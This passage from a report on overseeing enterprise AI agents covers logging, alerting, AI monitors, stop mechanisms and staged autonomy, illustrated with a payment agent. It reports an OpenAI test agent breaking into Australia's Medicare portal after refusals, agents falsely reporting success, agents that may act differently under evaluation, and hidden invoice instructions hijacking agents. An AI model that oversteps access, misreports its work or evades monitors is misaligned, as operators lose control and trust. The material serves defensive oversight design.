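Narrow tools and isolation limit what an agent can do in general. To address the semantic pivot, some researchers also want to limit the agent to what its current task requires. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a profile for each agent that lists its mission, permitted tasks, data boundaries and prohibited behaviour, so that a security check can refuse a request that uses only authorised tools but doesn't fit the agent's purpose. Computer Weekly suggests that a named person sign such a profile beforehand and decide on any request outside it, which would make the agent semi-autonomous for those requests.

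*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that turns the user's current request into a short-lived certificate, which can only narrow the agent's existing permissions for that request. An agent that is normally allowed to send payments couldn't send one while handling a request to summarise last month's spending.

The invoice agent often has no user request, but ordinary software could create a task whenever an invoice arrives. A task to pay invoice 2231 would let the agent read that supplier's record and the matching order and make one payment, but not read a competitor's prices. If the agent declared its own purpose instead, a hijacked agent could call anything "reconciliation" and pass the check. The same problem arises if a model decides which permissions a task needs after reading the invoice, since the invoice may contain hidden instructions.

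A declared task still doesn't control everything that happens to the data afterwards. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* acknowledges that its certificate supports a decision about one action and doesn't prove that later uses of the data are proper. If the invoice agent keeps notes between tasks, a price it read legitimately on Monday could appear in an email to a competitor on Tuesday. The company can prevent this leak by clearing the agent's memory after each invoice, but the agent would also forget useful details, such as a supplier's habit of billing twice.

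## Monitoring an agent continuously and stopping it

Continuous monitoring means recording and checking an agent's actions as they happen, so that a person or a program can intervene before errors add up. Even under its policy, the invoice agent could pay a printing firm for brochures that never arrived. No clerk approves its payments, so the company has to find such errors while the agent is running and stop it before it makes more.

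### What to record for each action

An investigator should be able to tell from the log who acted, on whose behalf, what the agent requested, how the policy software responded and what happened next. The example below is an invented record of one payment.

| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Time and serial number | 10:42:07, no. 88213 | A missing number reveals a missing record |
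| Agent | invoice-agent, version 14 | Identifies the account and its settings |
| Person behind it | None (the agent started itself) | Would name the clerk if she had asked for the payment |
| Request | Pay €900 to the furniture supplier's account, for invoice 2231 | Shows exactly what the agent tried to do |
| Policy decision | Allowed, policy version 9 | Separates a faulty rule from a faulty agent |
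| Result | Paid, with the bank's reference number | Lets staff trace the money |

The result has to come from the payment system, because agents often report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined nearly 12,000 test runs. Agents falsely claimed success in 3 per cent of the failed runs in one set of telecom tasks, and in 45 to 48 per cent in some other sets. If the invoice agent reports 400 payments but the bank rejected 12, the suppliers may notice first. Ordinary software could compare the log with the bank's list of payments every hour. A payment that appears only on the bank's list would be more worrying, because it would mean someone had bypassed the enforcement point.

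The log should also describe effects clearly enough for a checker to judge them. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) tested an AI monitor on recordings of agents doing office work. Its selection rules skipped two harmful browser clicks because the recordings identified buttons by number rather than by label. Wu and colleagues describe a user who asked an agent to deploy a project with a ready-made tool. An AI approver allowed the command, but the tool also overwrote the project's source code, which a list of changed files would have revealed. Such lists are also short. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, the median report of effects was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the full technical record.

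### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

In the design by Zhang and colleagues, records go to an isolated, append-only store, which accepts new records but never changes old ones. Agents can add records but cannot read or edit them. A hijacked agent could still send a false record, so at the invoice company the enforcement point should write the log itself, once before it sends a payment and again when the result arrives. If the store is unavailable, the enforcement point should refuse payments, as it does when the policy service is down.

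The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that a person review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. They also recommend recording an agent's prompts, memory and internal reasoning, but acknowledge that this produces very large and repetitive logs. The invoice company could keep the short payment records for years and the reasoning for a few months. Both contain suppliers' bank details, so the company should restrict who can read them, and it should never store a working access token in either.

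### Signals that deserve an alert

Monitoring software can watch for four kinds of change without understanding an invoice.

- A new kind of tool call may mean that the agent has strayed from its task. If the invoice agent has only ever read records and submitted payments, its first attempt to export the supplier file deserves an alert even if the policy blocks it.
- Refused requests matter most when they form a pattern. One refusal may be a mistyped order number, but ten attempts to pay the same blocked account suggest that the agent is looking for a way around the limit.
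- Unusual volume can mean a loop, a hijacked agent or a broken log. The agent normally makes 50 payments an hour, so both 150 and zero need an explanation.
- A change in the agent's privileges should raise an alert unless it matches a change that an administrator planned, because wider rights can disable the other limits.

Some harmful behaviour can be detected only from the order of events. Zhang and colleagues use rules that detect sensitive data reaching an agent, followed by an external message or transfer. A similar rule could raise an alert when the invoice agent reads one supplier's prices and then emails a competitor, even though its permissions allow both steps.

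These signals won't expose a fraudster who sends one plausible 900-euro invoice a week. The Five Eyes agencies also warn that detection tools tuned to normal behaviour can miss someone using a stolen agent identity until a clear anomaly appears. To catch these cases, the company needs other evidence, such as delivery records and samples of past payments.

### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent failed to get non-public data from a health statistics agency, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions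 sent through the public reporting page without a password. The agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. But the dates reported by Information Age and in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* show that the response was slow.

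| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the access | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw in the portal | 89 |

According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had clearly been refusing the agent's requests before the agent found another way in. Either OpenAI or the government could have watched for a series of refusals followed by a new kind of access. OpenAI found the incident only in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, which it began after the Hugging Face attack. Its records were good enough to reconstruct what had happened, but evidently nobody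 had acted on them in June. The government didn't notice either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will also examine why.

OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency, including 54 to detect the incident. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the other 30 to validating and investigating the facts. OpenAI then wrote to a mailbox for public tip-offs, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. OpenAI found no sign of continuing access, so the agent probably did no further harm during the delay, but anyone else who discovered the flaw could still have exploited it. The invoice company can keep an urgent warning from going unread by agreeing on emergency phone contacts with its bank and main suppliers in advance.

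### What slow detection costs

Containment time is the time from an agent's first wrong action until it can do no more harm. It determines the company's exposure, which is the money that could go astray in the meantime:

exposure = payments per hour × containment time in hours × average payment

The invoice agent pays 50 invoices an hour at 2,000 euros each, or 100,000 euros an hour. If the company takes six hours to notice a fault and the agent's access token works for another hour, the exposure is 700,000 euros, almost a full day's payments. If the company notices within 15 minutes and the token expires five minutes later, the exposure is about 33,000 euros.

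| Time to notice (invented figures) | Token works for another hour | Token works for another 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | €700,000 | €608,000 |
| 15 minutes | €125,000 | €33,000 |

A company that starts with slow detection and long-lived tokens would save 575,000 euros by speeding up detection alone, compared with about 92,000 by shortening token lifetimes alone. Once detection takes only 15 minutes, however, the hour-long token accounts for four fifths of the remaining loss.

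These figures apply if every payment is wrong and the agent keeps its normal pace. If a fault affects one invoice in ten, 20 minutes of containment time exposes only about 3,300 euros. An attacker would choose the largest payments the policy allows, so with a cap of 5,000 euros per payment, the same 20 minutes would expose about 83,000 euros. If the agent began to pay once a second, it could send 2.4 million euros in that time at the average amount. A limit of 60 payments an hour would reduce that to 40,000 euros, so the company needs a limit on the payment rate before it can rely on the formula.

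### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 payment in 1,000 is wrong, a tenth of the rate assumed in earlier examples. At 400 payments a day, that is an average of 0.4 wrong payments a day. A detector that catches 90 per cent of them raises 0.36 correct alarms a day, or about one every three working days. If it also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the correct payments, it raises about eight false alarms a day, so only about one in 23 of its alarms is correct.

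| Detector and conditions (invented figures) | Correct alarms per day | False alarms per day | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 0.36 | 8.0 | 4% |
| Catches 99% instead | 0.40 | 8.0 | 5% |
| Wrongly flags 0.2% instead | 0.36 | 0.8 | 31% |
| 1 payment in 100 is wrong instead | 3.6 | 7.9 | 31% |

Correct payments vastly outnumber wrong ones, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces most of the alarms. Reducing that share lowers the proportion of false alarms far more than catching more of the wrong payments does. A supplier that advertises only its product's catch rate therefore leaves out how often the product flags correct payments, which determines the workload.

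At ten minutes per alarm, a clerk would spend just under an hour and a half a day on alarms, compared with 13 hours and 20 minutes to check every invoice. But with 22 false alarms for each real one, she may begin to dismiss alarms as readily as reviewers approve routine requests, so the company should plant test cases here too. Someone also has to be available whenever the agent runs. If the agent can start itself overnight, the company needs a night rota, an automatic stop or a rule that confines the agent to office hours.

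If every alarm stopped the whole agent for ten minutes, the agent would lose about a sixth of its working day, nearly always to false alarms. The software could instead refuse only the flagged payment and leave it for a clerk to pay by hand, which would delay about eight correct invoices a day.

A full stop makes more sense when alarms cluster. Suppose the software halts the agent after five alarms within any 60 minutes. If false alarms occur independently, at about one an hour, they would trigger a halt about once every two weeks. If a fault made every payment wrong, the fifth alarm would come after about six payments, or seven minutes. In practice, false alarms are less evenly spread, since a batch of unusual but genuine invoices could trigger several at once, so the company should test the rule on past payments first. An unplanned change in privileges is rare and serious enough to justify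 an immediate stop by itself.

### AI models as monitors

An AI model can judge things that a counter can't, such as whether an invoice for catering fits an order for office chairs. Its mistakes affect the alarm figures in the same way. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 examples of good and bad behaviour in answering questions, writing code and reasoning. They found a consistent trade-off between missing bad behaviour and flagging harmless behaviour. They also trained a small model on kinds of misbehaviour that are easy to collect, but its improvement did not reliably extend to unfamiliar kinds. A monitor trained on last year's invoice frauds could similarly miss new kinds of fraud.

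When the AI monitor in the study by Zhang and colleagues checked every action, it caught 81.5 per cent of the unsafe runs. Using ordinary rules to choose which actions it checked cut its processing by 69 per cent but also lowered the catch rate. Most of its alarms were right because over half of the 149 test runs were unsafe, but at a company where 1 payment in 1,000 is bad, most would be false. The table below applies the study's rates to 400 payments, along with the rates Anthropic measured for its coding agent's auto mode in real sessions.

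| Monitor | Catches | Wrongly flags | False alarms per 400 payments | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47 | 0.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, rules choose | 72.8% | 5.9% | 24 | 1.2% |
| Anthropic, auto mode | 83% | 0.4% | 1.6 | 17% |

The comparison is only illustrative because Zhang and colleagues counted whole runs, Anthropic counted single actions, and neither tested payments. Error rates also vary with the material. On a separate set of 33 safe runs, the version that used rules wrongly flagged 24.2 per cent. The AI provider's own safeguards sometimes refused to process a suspicious record, and the researchers counted those runs as flagged, so some detections came from the safeguards rather than the monitor.

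An AI monitor has the advantage of not getting tired. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, auto mode's block rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer, unlike the human testers'. Among real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users generally chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

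Simple tools detect some faults better than AI models do. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* compared AI models with basic classifiers that use word statistics to spot false claims of success. For the same amount of human review, the classifiers found four to eight times as many false claims as the best AI model. Checking the agent's claims against the bank's records should be even more reliable.

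Developers also differ on what a monitor should read. Anthropic's classifier performed worse when given the agent's own messages and the output of its tools, which is one reason the company hides them from it. OpenAI's monitors read the agent's reasoning. Anthropic considers monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning complementary, because either may reveal a problem that the other misses. The Five Eyes agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems, but if the invoice company acts on an alarm from any one of them, it has to deal with the false alarms from all of them.

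### Ways to stop an agent

The company can respond to an alarm in steps, depending on how serious and how certain it is.

| Measure | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the agent's rights | The risky kind of action | All its other work |
| Refuse its calls at the enforcement point | New payments | Payments already on their way |
| Revoke its credentials | New logins, and requests that systems check again | Requests with a token that a system still accepts |
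| Halt its process | Further decisions by this agent | Its sub-agents, queued work and anyone using a stolen token |
| Reverse its effects | Harm that someone can still undo | Losses of money that nobody can recover |

When an alarm may be false, restricting the agent's permissions is a suitable response because it interrupts little of the agent's work. The agent could keep reading invoices and saving drafts while a clerk investigates. The Five Eyes guidance recommends rules that automatically restrict permissions when an agent behaves unexpectedly.

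If the alarm is serious, the company should first block payments at the enforcement point, since that takes effect on the next call. It can then revoke the credentials and halt the process. If staff only halted the process, a thief with a copied token could keep paying. Staff should save the agent's memory and files before deleting anything, because investigators may need them. The stop switch has to work without the agent's cooperation, and the clerk on duty needs the authority to use it without first finding a manager.

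In a notice of 24 July about the Hugging Face incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to make sure they can interrupt agents and, where necessary, reverse their actions. To reverse the agent's actions, staff at the invoice company first use the log to list every payment since the first wrong one. They then give the bank the reference numbers and restore any records the agent changed. They also need to check the agent's saved notes. If these contain an instruction from a forged invoice, the agent could repeat the error when restarted.

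### Cutting access in the middle of a session

An access token often works until it expires because the payment system checks only its signature and expiry time, without contacting the login server again. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines standard messages that let the login server report a change to cooperating systems while a session is still open. The profile covers "human or robotic users", so it can apply to an agent's account.

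1. The monitoring software counts five alarms in an hour and notifies the login server.
2. The login server revokes the agent's session and sends the payment system a "session revoked" message, which identifies the session and can include the time and the reason.
3. The payment system finds the matching session and refuses further requests, although the token has not expired.

Other messages allow milder responses. "Token claims change" reports a changed value in a token, such as a role that now permits only reading. "Credential change" reports, for example, that an administrator has revoked a certificate. "Risk level change" reports a new risk rating of low, medium or high for an account or device, and the payment system could respond to a high rating by lowering the agent's limits.

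When the problem took 15 minutes to notice and the token lasted an hour, the exposure was 125,000 euros. A "session revoked" message that took effect within one minute would reduce it to about 27,000 euros. This works only if the payment system receives the message and acts on it, so a short token lifetime remains a useful backup. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for messages about revoked sessions, changed credentials and the security status of devices, but a product need not support all three. A buyer should check which messages a product handles and test how quickly it responds.

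### Stopping sub-agents and queued work

If the invoice agent has created a sub-agent with its own token, revoking the parent's session may leave the sub-agent running. The login server needs the record of delegation to find all the parent's descendants and revoke their access too. A CAEP message can help by revoking every session that matches a combination of properties, such as a user and a device. But the Five Eyes agencies warn that operators can't always see which sub-agents an agent has started. The company can reduce this risk by refusing access to any sub-agent without a recorded parent.

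Anthropic's auto mode checks sub-agents at two points. It reviews the task when the main agent delegates it, because the sub-agent will treat the instruction as if it came from the user. When the sub-agent finishes, auto mode reviews everything the sub-agent did, since hidden instructions may have hijacked it along the way. The first check can block the task, but the second only adds a warning to the results. A company that wants to stop a sub-agent partway through a task therefore needs a separate way to do it.

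Commands that an agent has placed in another system's queue can also run after staff stop the agent. Anthropic reports that auto mode once blocked Claude from shutting down processes across about 2,000 computing units and from carrying out queued deletions that would have destroyed running training jobs. At the invoice company, the payment file the bank collects each evening could still contain 200 payments from an agent that staff stopped at noon. Each entry should carry the agent's name, and the program that releases the file should leave out entries from any stopped agent.

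The Five Eyes agencies recommend testing the procedures for detecting and containing a compromised agent. The invoice company could set up a test agent with one sub-agent and a queue of one-cent payments to the company's own account, then press the stop switch and record how long after that the last payment arrives. The exposure formula should use that measured time, which may be much longer than the token's official lifetime.

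## Choosing an agent's level and changing it

Once a company has tested its agent's stop switch and the limits on what the agent can do, it can decide how much the agent may do alone. The decision depends on more than the agent's ability. A company can restrict a capable agent, just as it can require a second signature on payments from an experienced accountant.

### The level an agent could work at and the level it gets

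In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a review procedure for ExxonMobil, the oil company where they work. Reviewers first rate what the agent can do, from C1 (it only returns a result when called) to C5 (it could run a whole operation). That rating sets the highest level the company may allow, on a matching scale from A1 to A5. The reviewers then decide whether the risk at that level is acceptable, and choose a lower level if it isn't. If the risk is too high even at A1, where a person starts every task, the system needs a redesign.

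They describe two systems that the company runs one level below their ability. One finds gaps in data from drilling sensors, diagnoses the cause and starts a repair. It could do this alone (C4), but a person approves the important repairs (A3) because a bad one can corrupt data that other systems use. Each of its sub-agents rates only C3, but together they reach C4. The invoice company should likewise rate its agent and the sub-agent that reads scans as one system.

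The other system helps engineers with about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision (A3), but the company only lets it give advice (A2). Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent source, and engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. Zheng and colleagues give no error or incident figures for either system, so it is unclear whether the procedure prevents losses.

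Their A3 level includes both agents that wait for approval and agents that act without it when someone can reverse or limit the effects. The supervised and semi-autonomous invoice agents could both be A3, so the company would still need to list which payments need approval. The rule that permission can't exceed capability also suits open-ended work better than narrow tasks. A bank's standing order can't reason, yet it safely pays the rent every month without approval because the account and amount are fixed.

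### Five questions to answer in order

The invoice company could choose a level by answering five questions for each kind of payment. A bad answer to any question can lower the level, and good answers to the others can't make up for it.

1. **Does the law require a person?** If so, that person stays involved, however good the agent's record is.
2. **Can anyone undo the harm?** Zheng and colleagues contrast a change to program code, which staff can reverse, with a command to a chemical plant, which they can't. If nobody can undo the harm, the company must know the largest possible loss and be able to bear it.
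3. **Are the safeguards working?** The company needs recent test results, because a stop switch that nobody has ever pressed may not work.
4. **What does the record show?** The number of payments that someone has checked matters more than the number of months the agent has run.
5. **Who answers for the result?** A named person has to accept the level and its largest possible loss before the agent starts.

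Asking the questions in this order saves work because the company can answer the first two before the agent makes any payments and the third within days, while a useful record can take months to build.

### Where the law requires a person

The EU's AI Act bases its strictest duties on how a system is used, so even a supervised agent can be "high-risk". FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists job screening, credit scoring and education among the high-risk uses. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it runs, and to intervene or stop it. It doesn't generally require them to approve each decision, so a high-risk agent could in principle run without an approval gate.

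These duties are law but don't apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The later date applies to AI inside medical devices.

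The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include decisions made with a person's explicit consent, but that person can still demand that a human step in. A bank whose agent refuses loans without human involvement could therefore meet the AI Act's oversight rule and still breach the GDPR. If an employee approves every refusal without reading it, the bank will struggle to show that a person made the decision.

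A public authority that lets an agent reject benefit claims faces the same restriction, unless a law authorises the automated decision. One safer use, described by Safin and Balta, is an agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings for officials. It can run alone under strict rules because it can't alter any official record. In another of their examples, an agent prepares a complete case file, and an official signs it off before it enters the record. They also cite research in which people found decisions fully delegated to AI less fair than decisions that involved an official, which is a reason to keep an official involved even where the law doesn't require it.

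Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports that the May update drew on feedback from over 60 organisations. The framework asks organisations to limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

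Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), goes further. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* reports that MAS issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover AI agents at all financial institutions and take effect a year later. The law firm Hogan Lovells described the draft guidelines as supervisory expectations. A bank that ignored them would have to explain itself to its supervisor, even though they are not legislation. TechNode Global reported that the draft called for human oversight, testing, monitoring and control of changes, in proportion to the risk.

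MAS doesn't expect a person to approve every action an agent takes. Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* describes a separate MAS framework that covers how an agent's actions are authorised and when human oversight begins. MAS says companies have applied it to agents that make routine payments within preset limits.

| Rule | Binding? | Applies from |
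|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, oversight of standalone high-risk systems | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Already applies |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | No | Voluntary since January 2026 |
| MAS guidelines for financial institutions | Not legislation, but the supervisor expects compliance | 7 October 2027 |

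Paying suppliers' invoices is probably not a high-risk use under the AI Act, and a payment to a company isn't a decision about a person. But the invoice company should look more closely at Article 22 if its agent can block payments to freelancers, who may depend on the money. If the company is in the EU, the AI Act already requires it to take measures to develop its staff's understanding of AI, according to Data Protection Report.

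### What a clean record proves

Suppose clerks have checked 3,000 of the agent's payments and found no errors. If the true error rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of finding none would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent. The company can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. At 400 payments a day, the agent makes 3,000 payments in seven and a half working days. But at that volume, an error rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean 0.4 errors a day, or eight a month.

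For any long clean run, a good approximation is:

highest plausible error rate = 3 ÷ number of payments checked

| Payments checked, no errors (invented figures) | Working days | Error rate could still be | Errors per day could still be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.75 | 1% | 4 |
| 3,000 | 7.5 | 0.1% | 0.4 |
| 30,000 | 75 | 0.01% | 0.04 |

After an error-free run of any length, an agent could still plausibly average three errors per run of that length. A single error doesn't ruin the record. One error in 3,000 payments raises the highest plausible error rate from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent.

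The calculation assumes that the clerks would have noticed every error. If they catch only half, a clean record of 3,000 payments is compatible with an error rate of 0.2 per cent, or 0.8 errors a day. Checking only a sample takes much longer. The 5 per cent sample of small payments described earlier is 18 payments a day, so 3,000 checks would take over eight months. A clean record may mean very little for a system like ExxonMobil's oil-field adviser, because nobody can verify its conclusions independently.

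A count of wrong payments can also miss the model's mistakes. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed method for testing business AI, recommends measuring wrong content and wrong actions separately. If the invoice agent misreads an account number and the policy software refuses the payment, no money is lost, but the company should still record the model's error. Otherwise it might credit the model with the software's success and loosen the software's limits.

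The record provides the least evidence about the largest payments. Only 300 of the 3,000 invoices would be for 5,000 euros or more, so the error rate for these could still be as high as 1 per cent. That would mean 0.4 wrong payments a day, worth 4,400 euros. The highest plausible rate for the 2,700 smaller invoices also allows about 0.4 errors a day, but those would be worth only 400 euros.

### When the record stops being evidence

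The formula works only if future payments resemble past ones and errors are independent. Errors would not be independent if, for example, the agent misread every invoice with a certain layout. If the 3,000 invoices came from 300 suppliers, the company has in effect tested only 300 layouts, and about 1 per cent of layouts could still cause errors.

A change to the agent or its work can make the record irrelevant. A new model may read invoices differently, a new tool makes new kinds of mistakes possible, and a first batch of invoices from another country may follow unfamiliar tax rules. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, warns that developers can tune an agent to a chosen degree of autonomy but can't guarantee it will stay there, partly because new tasks arise. It therefore recommends measuring autonomy while the agent runs.

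A clean record is almost no evidence that an agent can resist attacks. If the agent fails on one invoice in a million, it will probably pay 3,000 honest invoices without error, but an attacker who discovers what makes it fail can send that exact invoice every day. The company needs people who deliberately try to fool the agent, and it should count their results separately from the ordinary record.

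The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, so a record from a trial period may also be unreliable. An invoice agent probably doesn't need to behave this way to do its job, but the company can reduce the risk by using evidence from ordinary working days.

### How much evidence is enough?

Whether a review is worth keeping depends on what it costs and how much loss it prevents. Suppose a clerk costs 40 euros an hour. On the earlier figures, with an error rate of 1 per cent, her review prevents 1,650 euros of loss an hour on large invoices and 150 euros on small ones. The review stops paying for itself when the error rate is so low that she prevents less than 40 euros of loss an hour.

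| Invented figures | Large invoices | Small invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate at which review only just pays | 0.024% | 0.27% |
| Checked payments needed, with no errors | About 12,400 | About 1,120 |
| Working days needed | 309 | 3 |

Considering only ordinary errors, the company could justify removing approval for small payments after three days. For large payments, it would need more than 15 months without an error, because large invoices are few and each mistake is expensive. Small payments still need limits and attack tests before approval is removed, since these figures leave out fraudsters who target payments that nobody reviews.

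### Who answers for the result?

Zheng and colleagues advise organisations never to give an agent more autonomy than they are prepared to be accountable for. At the invoice company, the responsible finance manager should see the largest loss the limits allow in a day and either accept it or ask for tighter limits. If nobody with authority over the money will accept that loss, the agent has too much autonomy.

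The law might one day shift some of the liability for AI agents from users to developers. In the policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025) take British law on self-driving cars as a model. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge of a car isn't criminally liable for how it drives itself, and the manufacturer or software developer is responsible instead. Soder and colleagues propose something similar for compensation claims over AI agents. Users would remain largely liable for agents with little autonomy, and developers would take on more of the liability as autonomy rises and users lose control.

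The comparison with cars is only partly convincing for the invoice agent. The company chooses which accounts its agent may pay, how much it may spend and who watches it, whereas a passenger can't change a car's safety limits. Soder and colleagues recognise this to some extent by suggesting that users should have a duty to configure agents with reasonable care. Their classification is a proposal for courts and lawmakers, so for now the company should assume that it will bear the loss from a wrong payment unless its contract with the agent's supplier clearly provides otherwise.

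### A promotion plan in stages

The company could begin with every payment waiting for approval and remove approval in stages. The figures in this plan are invented.

| Stage | What the agent pays without approval | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised | Nothing | The policy software blocks every harmful test payment |
| 2. Small trial | Regular suppliers, up to €200 an invoice and €2,000 a day | 3,000 fully checked proposals without an error, and a successful stop drill |
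| 3. Semi-autonomous | Invoices under €5,000, within the account and daily limits | A month in which the bank's list of payments matches the log, and outside testers fail to redirect a payment |
| 4. Fully autonomous | Every invoice the policy allows, up to a fixed cap, while software refuses the rest | About 12,400 large invoices without an error, fresh attack tests, and a manager who accepts the largest daily loss |

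The agent still prepares all 400 payments during the small trial, so evidence about its accuracy builds up as fast as before. The trial mainly tests the systems around the agent. If the log has gaps or nobody receives an alarm, the company finds out while it can lose at most 2,000 euros a day.

The Five Eyes agencies similarly advise organisations to deploy agents in phases, gradually increasing access and autonomy, and to use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's role or cut it back after failures. They don't give any thresholds, so each organisation has to set its own. Their low-risk rule might still exclude anything beyond the small trial. Access and autonomy should not increase on the same day, because that would make it harder for the company to tell which change caused a new error.

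Researchers have proposed more formal versions. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level. *Soei* (2026) sets evidence requirements for five levels of coding agent. The highest level, which lets an agent release software unattended, requires records that others can replay, and the agent automatically loses that level if results worsen. Both are designs, so neither can show that its thresholds are right.

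### Moving an agent back down

The company should decide in advance which events will cause the agent to lose autonomy, because after a failure, people under pressure to keep suppliers happy may find reasons to make an exception.

| Trigger (invented plan) | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent pays a wrong account | Every payment waits until staff find the cause |
| The log or the monitoring fails | Every payment waits until it works again |
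| The responsible manager leaves without a successor | Every payment waits until someone takes over |
| An unfamiliar kind of invoice arrives | Invoices of that kind wait |
| The model, tools or instructions change | The agent returns to stage 1 for a fresh review |

Software should lower an agent's level automatically when it can detect the trigger. *Soei* proposes this for coding agents, which would lose a level if, for example, a model upgrade made a key measure worse. Any clerk should also be able to lower the invoice agent's level, but raising it should require the finance manager and a second person, because a mistaken promotion can do far more harm than a mistaken demotion, which wastes some clerks' time.

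Demotion works only if people are available to review the agent's work. Checking every invoice takes two clerks, so a company that moved them to other jobs after promoting the agent couldn't return to stage 1 immediately. It could have the remaining staff approve urgent payments and delay the other payments, but it would need to know beforehand which suppliers can't wait. The clerks should also keep reviewing some invoices in normal times so that they remember how.

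Zheng and colleagues designed their procedure so that a company can raise or lower an agent's level without reassessing its capability. That saves time when only the circumstances have changed, for instance when the company has become better at undoing mistakes. It doesn't help after a model update, which may have changed the capability itself.

After an update, the invoice company can first run the new model on past invoices without sending payments, and examine every case where its proposal differs from the correct payment. It can then repeat the attack tests, because running old invoices doesn't replace them, and run the agent at stage 1 for at least seven and a half days. If the new model does worse, the company can go back to the old version, provided it kept the old settings and the supplier still offers the old model. The Five Eyes agencies recommend keeping a known good version to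 return to.

Frequent model updates make full autonomy hard to justify for large payments. Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 after about two months. In that time, or about 40 working days, the invoice agent handles only 1,600 large invoices. Even if it makes no errors on them, its true error rate could be as high as 0.19 per cent, about eight times the rate at which review stops paying for itself. Past invoices can provide some of the missing evidence, if the company has enough of them. But reviewing the large invoices takes a clerk only 80 minutes a day, so the company might sensibly stay at stage 3.

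### Can an outsider check a claimed level?

A customer or auditor may want to know whether an agent waits for approval as its owner claims. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried to find out by reading code without running it. Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, on what each application could do, where it ran, how its steps were organised, whether it consulted people and whether anyone could observe it.

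The raters jointly judged that eight of the ten applications could run arbitrary code and that seven never consulted the user once they had started. The raters' agreement was 0.64 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed about as well on human involvement (0.65), but poorly on what actions an agent could take (0.30), partly because developers can add their own tools. This is a serious weakness because an auditor who overlooks a payment tool will misjudge the agent, even if she reads the approval settings carefully.

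Details in the code can change an agent's level. AutoGen has a setting that makes an agent seek human input after every step, but if the developer has also set an automatic reply, the agent may continue after a delay. An auditor who saw only the first setting would call the agent supervised. In some applications, one sub-agent consulted a person while others did not. The code also may not match the running system, because an administrator can change a threshold in the live settings.

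Feng and colleagues also propose observing the agent at work through the "assisted evaluation" described earlier, which measures how much help an agent needs rather than what its software makes it wait for. A person or another AI stands by to help and keeps a record. The evaluator can save time by starting at the level the developer claims, then giving less help if the agent succeeds and more if it fails.

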